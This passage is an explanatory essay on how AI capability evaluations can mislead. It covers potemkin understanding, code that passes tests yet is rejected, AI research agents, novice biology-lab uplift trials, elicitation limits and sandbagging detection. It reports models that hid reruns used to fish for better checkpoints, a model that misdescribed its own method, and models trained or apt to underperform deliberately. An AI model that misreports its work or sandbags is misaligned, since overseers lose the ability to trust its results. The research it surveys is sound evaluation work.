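Finally, the tester should work out how much of the claimed range the failures cover. The ring positions that KataGo misplays are a tiny part of normal Go. The models' failures at the Tower of Hanoi cover every size above about eight disks, which is nearly all possible puzzles, though few people would need a model to write out such long solutions. Reporting that a model fails above about eight disks, rather than that it can't reason, lets readers decide whether the failure matters to them.

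### When an excuse goes too far

Someone defending a system's competence can name a new obstacle each time a tester removes one. To limit such excuses, Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as an obstacle only if it worsens performance and is separate from the ability being tested. In a history exam, for example, writing legibly is separate from knowing history, but remembering what happened is not.

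It isn't always clear whether a failure comes from the competence being tested or from a separate skill that the task also requires. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly.

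People also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet, but they can look back at it, so this may be easier for them. The excuse is fair because it can be tested. If counting is the only problem, a model with a reliable way to count should do about as well on the shuffled alphabet as on the ordinary one. If it still does much worse, the excuse fails. Lawsen's argument about limited room for output could be tested in a similar way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures with short answers counted against it.

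Real obstacles are common enough that a tester can't ignore them, and in safety testing poor prompts can hide an ability that matters. Anyone who attributes a failure to an obstacle should say in advance what would happen without it.

### Can looking inside settle the question?

When a model's answers are ambiguous, researchers can try to see how it produces them. Arithmetic is a good case for this because its general methods are well known.

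In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, solved arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. The numbers went up to 1,000, and the models had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. To find which parts of a model mattered, the researchers replaced one part's activity with its activity during a different problem and checked how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to explain most of the correct answers.

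Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but many of them make it slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

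Nikankin and colleagues had trouble explaining the model's mistakes even with this "bag of heuristics". They had expected fewer rules to apply to the sums it got wrong, but slightly more did. The rules just supported the right answer a little less strongly. The researchers also warn that they chose the categories of rules themselves, and that these models treat a number such as 226 as one unit, so a model that reads each digit separately might add differently.

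Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single method. They studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models store numbers along a spiral and add them by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Nikankin and colleagues regard a related account as only part of a more complicated mechanism. So researchers who look inside a model can disagree about whether it has a general method, just as people disagree about KataGo's games.

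Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that it doesn't use the school method either. Some of its internal features work like entries in a small table, so that a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 favour an answer ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the total. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's summary, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes another calculation in which the model settled on the result first and then worked out steps that led to it. A model's own explanation of its method is therefore much less reliable than an examination of its internal steps.

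None of this shows that the models can't add. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method must be shallow if people don't use it. A model with an unfamiliar method that works for all numbers is competent at addition. If a model has many small rules instead, examining its internals can suggest which sums the rules might not cover, but the tester still has to give the model some sums to find out.

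In one case, though, researchers found an ability inside a network that its answers had hidden. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on sums in which the numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. Millière and Rathkopf report that the network had already formed a general method but still got new sums wrong because answers memorised earlier in training interfered. Its scores improved once further training had removed those memorised answers. A tester who saw only the wrong answers would have concluded that the network had no general method.

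Researchers can sometimes fully explain how a very small model does a task. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model whose method for adding whole numbers was completely checked. Nobody has done this for a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, since a complete account had proved difficult. The team now focuses on tools that can help with safety sooner, including ones that translate a model's internal activity into text. It doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. One reason for the change is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a tester to read.

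## Does passing an exam show that a model can do the real work, including dangerous work?

A short exam can show that a person understands a subject because people make mistakes in familiar ways. Some pupils add ½ and ⅓ by adding the top numbers and then the bottom ones, which gives ⅖. They do the same with other fractions, so a teacher needs only one question to catch this mistake. A language model may make mistakes that no teacher has seen, and an exam written for people can miss those. Even a model that answers every question well may be unable to do the work the exam qualifies people for.

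### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a *keystone set* as a minimal set of questions that only people who understand a concept will get entirely right. One of the paper's example concepts is the haiku, which in its usual English form has three lines of five, seven and five syllables.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only three ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, some accept any three short lines, and some think a haiku also has to rhyme. An examiner can catch all three groups with two unrhymed poems, one with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and one with lines of 5, 7 and 5. The first two groups will wrongly accept the first poem, and the third group will wrongly reject the second. Anyone who judges both poems correctly must understand haikus, so the two poems are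 a keystone set.

A model might have a misunderstanding that isn't on the list. For example, it might accept any poem about nature as a haiku. If the 5-8-5 poem is about a bus and the real haiku is about a frog, the model will judge both correctly without counting syllables.

In Mancoridis and colleagues' formal version, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of examples *S* is a keystone set if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*, and no smaller part of *S* guarantees this. The guarantee extends to models only if they misunderstand the concept in the same ways as people. When a model passes the keystone questions but has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages with nothing behind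 their facades.

An exam is a set of adversarial probes aimed at the shortcuts people take. A model's score still predicts how it will do on more questions from the same source, but it is doubtful evidence that the model can do everything else a person with the same score could do.

### Defining a concept and then using it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models made mistakes when using concepts they had defined correctly.

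| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a named player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it look worse than it is. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

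A teacher might want a student to use a concept a few times as well as define it. Mancoridis and colleagues added a similar requirement to the keystone, counting a model as understanding a concept only if it also answered ten classification questions correctly. This improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a strict standard, since a model that gets 90% of such questions right would meet it only about 35% of the time.

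People might also fail the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but selected examples can't show how often people would fail. The psychology questions asked whether Reddit posts showed particular biases, which people might well disagree about. Without a human baseline, it's hard to say how much of the 28% or 40% is due to the questions rather than the models.

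Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its own examples were valid. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. Such conflicts can't fully explain the models' errors, because DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but still got about half of the editing tasks wrong.

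In a third test, the models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, but then did not mark its own answer as correct. A person who knows what a third cousin is could make the same mistake by losing count.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be much lower today. Whatever the exact rates, the argument about exams applies to any system whose mistakes differ from those the examiner had in mind.

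### Code that passes its tests

Software projects check new code with tests, small programs that run the code and compare its results with the correct ones. Many benchmarks grade models the same way because it is fast and cheap. A human programmer who can fix a fault usually also knows how to document the repair and fit it into the rest of the project, so the tests don't need to check for that.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects for its *Research Update* (2025). The agent's code passed all the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to use. One of the four didn't do what the task required, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person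 would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's incomplete code could still have saved time.

In a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five models had written for problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, without being told which patches were human.

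The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models' scores still averaged 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

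The comparison with human programmers isn't equal, because they usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Automatic tests can also produce false fails. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. To check for this, METR showed maintainers some failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. False passes were much more common on this benchmark.

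### Whole research projects

Tests can check code, but nobody can write one for a research question whose answer is still unknown. So in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade its work. The agent couldn't have seen the answer in its training data, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

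They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and access to rented processors. The agents reviewed earlier research, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

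The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had more than half their model budget left at the end.

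Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The study used only two questions, and no human researcher tried to answer them in six days. Human papers often fail review too. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted.

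However, the scores of 1 and 2 are too low to explain as bad luck with reviewers, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had many of the same faults. The agents' success with the engineering is also convincing. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

In a related test by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

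The models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Someone who graded only the write-ups could have wrongly passed both models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied reported their negative results honestly, so a grader can't assume that a model's write-up will be either candid or misleading.

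The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is still difficult for models even when they don't have to come up with it.

More recent results also fall well short of full marks. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks, each with a working solution to improve. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between that solution's score and the best possible score. Since the best possible score can be 100% accuracy, human researchers might not close the whole gap either.

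A model that can't finish a project alone can still speed up research a great deal, because people can supply the judgment and leave the engineering to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) discusses a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

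### Exam scores and paid work

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports Fable 5.2's scores on both.

| Test | Best score when the test was new | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
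|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

The 33-point gap doesn't measure how much the exam overstates the model's ability, because the two scales aren't comparable. A harder exam would shrink the gap without changing the model. People might not score 100% on the index either, because a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one's work. But an employer who took 74.2% as the share of jobs the model could do would be badly wrong, as would one who had relied on the 2.5% from a year earlier.

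Partial marks can mislead in a similar way. Epoch tested whether AI models could do some of its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked them against the standards it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

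Missed requirements add up over a job, as wrong moves did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a job has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten in about 1% of jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for employees. Models can already do some simpler tasks, and Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

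### Biology questions and laboratory work

False fails matter most when the work is dangerous. Testers often start with written questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test is one of several benchmarks of biological knowledge and problem-solving, and leading models have beaten experts on tests of this kind. A good score is evidence of practical skill in a human virologist, since few people learn to solve laboratory problems on paper without working in a laboratory. A model can get the same score without that experience, and so can a beginner who copies its answers.

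A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets to use a model, can test whether it helps beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability.

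*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

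Participants had a four-hour lesson in using models and then up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, which included measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells and harder procedures. Together the tasks represented the work of making a virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it themselves, and they could try as often as they liked. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks.

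| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues included all participants. Among participants who attended regularly, the difference in growing cells was significant, but that comparison is weaker because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

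The group with models also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models succeeded on 21 of those steps. In a pooled analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lower the success rate, to 2.62.

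That range does not quite overlap with the range from the computer-based tasks, 2.63 to 6.87. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a ratio of correct answers, the other is a ratio of completed laboratory tasks, and the participants were different. Still, the models seem to have helped novices far more with questions than with laboratory work.

### Did the exam exaggerate, or did the trial miss something?

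The written tests may have overstated what the models could do for a beginner. Laboratory work requires manual skill that comes with practice and the ability to notice that something looks wrong, which are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the transcripts, Hong and colleagues also found that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but made frequent errors in a harder task that needed exact designs and materials. As the trial went on, the people using models came to think the models were helping them less.

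But the trial may also have missed a real effect, mainly because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. If models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

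The participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models. They had only four hours of training, and the computer-based study suggests that novices often get less help from a model than it can give. In the laboratory trial, though, people who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence against lack of use as the explanation, but it doesn't show what skilled use would have achieved.

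The models are also out of date, since the trial ended in August 2025, more than a year before Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model might make fewer of the design errors that held participants back, but they would still have to do the hands-on work themselves.

Both explanations are probably partly right. An experiment could help separate them by giving a trained technician the same model-written instructions that novices had failed with. If the technician followed them exactly and also failed, the instructions would be the likely cause. If the technician succeeded, the novices' lack of practical skill would be the more likely cause.

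## How much probing is needed to say that a dangerous capability is absent?

When novices using AI models failed at laboratory tasks in 2025, the cause could have been the models or the way the novices used them. Anyone trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability faces the same problem. The worry in a safety test is a false fail, rather than the false pass feared in a Turing test, because a false fail could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

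*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) explains why the second kind of mistake is hard to rule out. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits an ability if it does well on typical questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply much of the ability. A model may therefore possess an ability even if no prompt tried so far has brought it out, and a tester can't try every prompt.

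### What better elicitation adds

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts an evaluator uses to get a system's best performance. Prompting takes the least effort. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. An evaluator who didn't know about that phrase at the time would have badly underestimated the model. The phrase adds little to current reasoning models, which already work step by step.

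Tools and surrounding software can raise a model's score a lot or very little. OpenAI's adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves, raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 62.7% to 99.9%. A tool for running code raised a typical score on the research problems in *EternalMath* by about two percentage points. An evaluator can't tell in advance how large the gain will be.

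Repeated attempts help because a user may need only one success. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that it fails 100 independent attempts in a row is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |

An evaluator who allowed five attempts at this task would see no success nine times out of ten.

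The calculation assumes that the model has the same 2% chance on every attempt. A model that scores 2% on 100 different tasks might instead always solve two of them and never solve the other 98, so extra attempts would add nothing. Real results fall between these two cases. *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024) reported that a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults in one attempt, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. If every fault had been equally hard, 25 attempts would have fixed almost 99% of them.

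The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run each piece of code and keep the one that works, but a beginner with 100 sets of laboratory instructions would need weeks to find out which was right.

A model with a larger token limit can work longer on a single attempt, so a score under a small limit shows only what the model can do within that limit. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

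The last step is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Researchers could measure how much of a hidden ability this recovered because they had hidden the ability themselves.

### Models that need a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password. They could tell how much they had recovered by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password, but an evaluator testing an ordinary model has no such comparison.

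For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, training on one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains far less information than a full solution.

The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything the researchers had hidden. Training on one category of maths problems restored performance on the others. Training a model on code could also restore its maths performance, and vice versa, even when the two had different passwords.

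The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, performance stayed well below the level reached with the password, however many examples they added. This matters for tests of abilities that exceed those of the people or models providing the examples. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the evidence such a test provides.

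Evaluators without good demonstrations can let the model try many problems and reward its correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but it depends on the model already getting some answers right. One locked model imitated a program so bad at maths that it almost never produced a correct solution, so there was very little to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities that models hide for other reasons may be harder to restore. In a small experiment, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to restore the hidden ability as models that learned the rule afterwards.

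Later work has mostly supported fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that fine-tuning revealed hidden abilities in a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues when a simpler way of adjusting a model's internal activity failed. Le and colleagues found a more precise adjustment that recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. But the right adjustment depended on how the model had come to underperform, which an evaluator of an unfamiliar model may not know.

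### Looking for models that hold back

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners arranged to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and the other team had to find those two.

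The evaluators spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperformers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. One of the harmless models was a copy of a small public model that the first team had padded to look bigger, so the evaluators expected more of it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

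Prompting was the most misleading method. Some harmless models improved as much as the underperformers did, even when the prompt was unrelated to the task. Different harmless models also responded to different prompts.

The evaluators had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models. Training on one demonstration fully restored the abilities of the underperformer they had missed. The other model underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the evaluators ran out of time before they could set up training for those. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

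But training also raised some harmless models' scores, by up to 10 points on most tests, and the evaluators still judged only two of the five models correctly. Training can also exaggerate a model's hidden ability, since the password improved the second underperformer's hacking score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove underperformance, which it did reliably, but are more cautious about using it to identify which models are underperforming. They tested only ten models, including a practice round, with one team of evaluators, so their results can't establish a general detection rate.

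Evaluators can also look for evidence that a model was trying. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and that it caught many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. Reviewing reasoning is limited by the fact that newer models write out less of it, and an outsider can't easily verify a company's answers to a checklist.

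### From a thousand probes to millions of uses

Even with perfect elicitation, a test covers far fewer requests than a model will eventually receive. If 1,000 random probes produce no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At that rate, ten million similar requests would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers. The true number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish that from 30,000.

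To lower the limit to one dangerous answer in ten million requests, an evaluator would need about 30 million probes that all drew safe answers. Few evaluators could pay experts to check that many answers.

The number of dangerous answers the limit allows depends heavily on which requests count as similar to the probes. If the 1,000 probes all asked for help with a weapon, the limit applies to requests of that kind and not to requests for recipes. If one request in 10,000 is of that kind, ten million uses would include 1,000 such requests, and the limit would allow about three dangerous answers. People who want such answers will keep rewording their requests, so random probes may not represent those requests well.

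Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that a given prompt will produce a dangerous answer. The usual method records only whether each answer was dangerous. The probability may be one in a million even if every answer researchers see is a refusal. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write, so researchers can calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

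They then look at how this probability grows for the most dangerous prompt as the number of prompts increases. The following figures are invented to illustrate the method.

| Prompts | Probability of a dangerous answer to the worst prompt | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

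Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts brings the exponent a third closer to zero. Jones and colleagues found that real models roughly follow this kind of pattern, though the fraction varies. If *p* is the probability, a plot of −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of prompts is then a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extend it.

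To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the prompts and compared them with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all settings the figure was 72%, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some of the misses were very large.

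For safety, the direction of the errors matters more. The method underestimated the probability, and so gave false reassurance, in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution instead of its most dangerous end. A developer using the first method would therefore be too worried more often than too relaxed.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, though many different wordings could help a person. A smaller test used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as useful if it contained a key word. In that test, three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

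The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 probes to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million, a thousand times further than the experiments did. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to hold at that scale, but they haven't tested this. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for attackers who learn from their failures. Searching directly for a prompt that works partly addresses this problem, but it can find prompts too strange for anyone to type, or miss prompts that people would use.

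### What evaluators have to do

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods must minimise the risk that testers underestimate a model or that the model deceives them. They must also match what potential misusers could do, so a company worried about well-funded hackers shouldn't test with one prompt and a small budget. The code's examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its computing time, tools, surrounding software and prompts.

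The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a serious risk. This is sensible for a small model that fails even the easiest parts of a task. For a leading model, a weaker method probably could not rule out what a stronger one might find. Developers can also show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

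Developers' practices vary. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their tests. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers mentions flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in some tests about weapons. At the 2% success rate in the example above, all five attempts would usually fail.

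Outside evaluators gained more access in 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. They also learn little from a quick test about the company's monitoring, or about whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

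In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. In the first report from this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

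OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, lists four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours, 25 times what the evaluators in the sandbagging contest spent on their first attempt. But Apollo's team is studying whether models subvert human control, a much broader question than which of five models is deliberately underperforming on a few tests.

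More hours don't help if evaluators can't see what they need. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access in OpenAI's pilot was much more restricted than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Apollo did negotiate the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. This is valuable because readers who know about a gap are less likely to mistake an inconclusive result for a clean one.

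### Running out of hard tasks

When a weaker model couldn't do an easier task that a dangerous task depended on, evaluators could argue that it probably couldn't do the dangerous task either. They can't use this argument once models pass the easier tasks.

METR's main measure of a model is its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). At that rate, it would double during Apollo's four months at OpenAI, so a finding that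 an ability is absent can be out of date by the time it is published.

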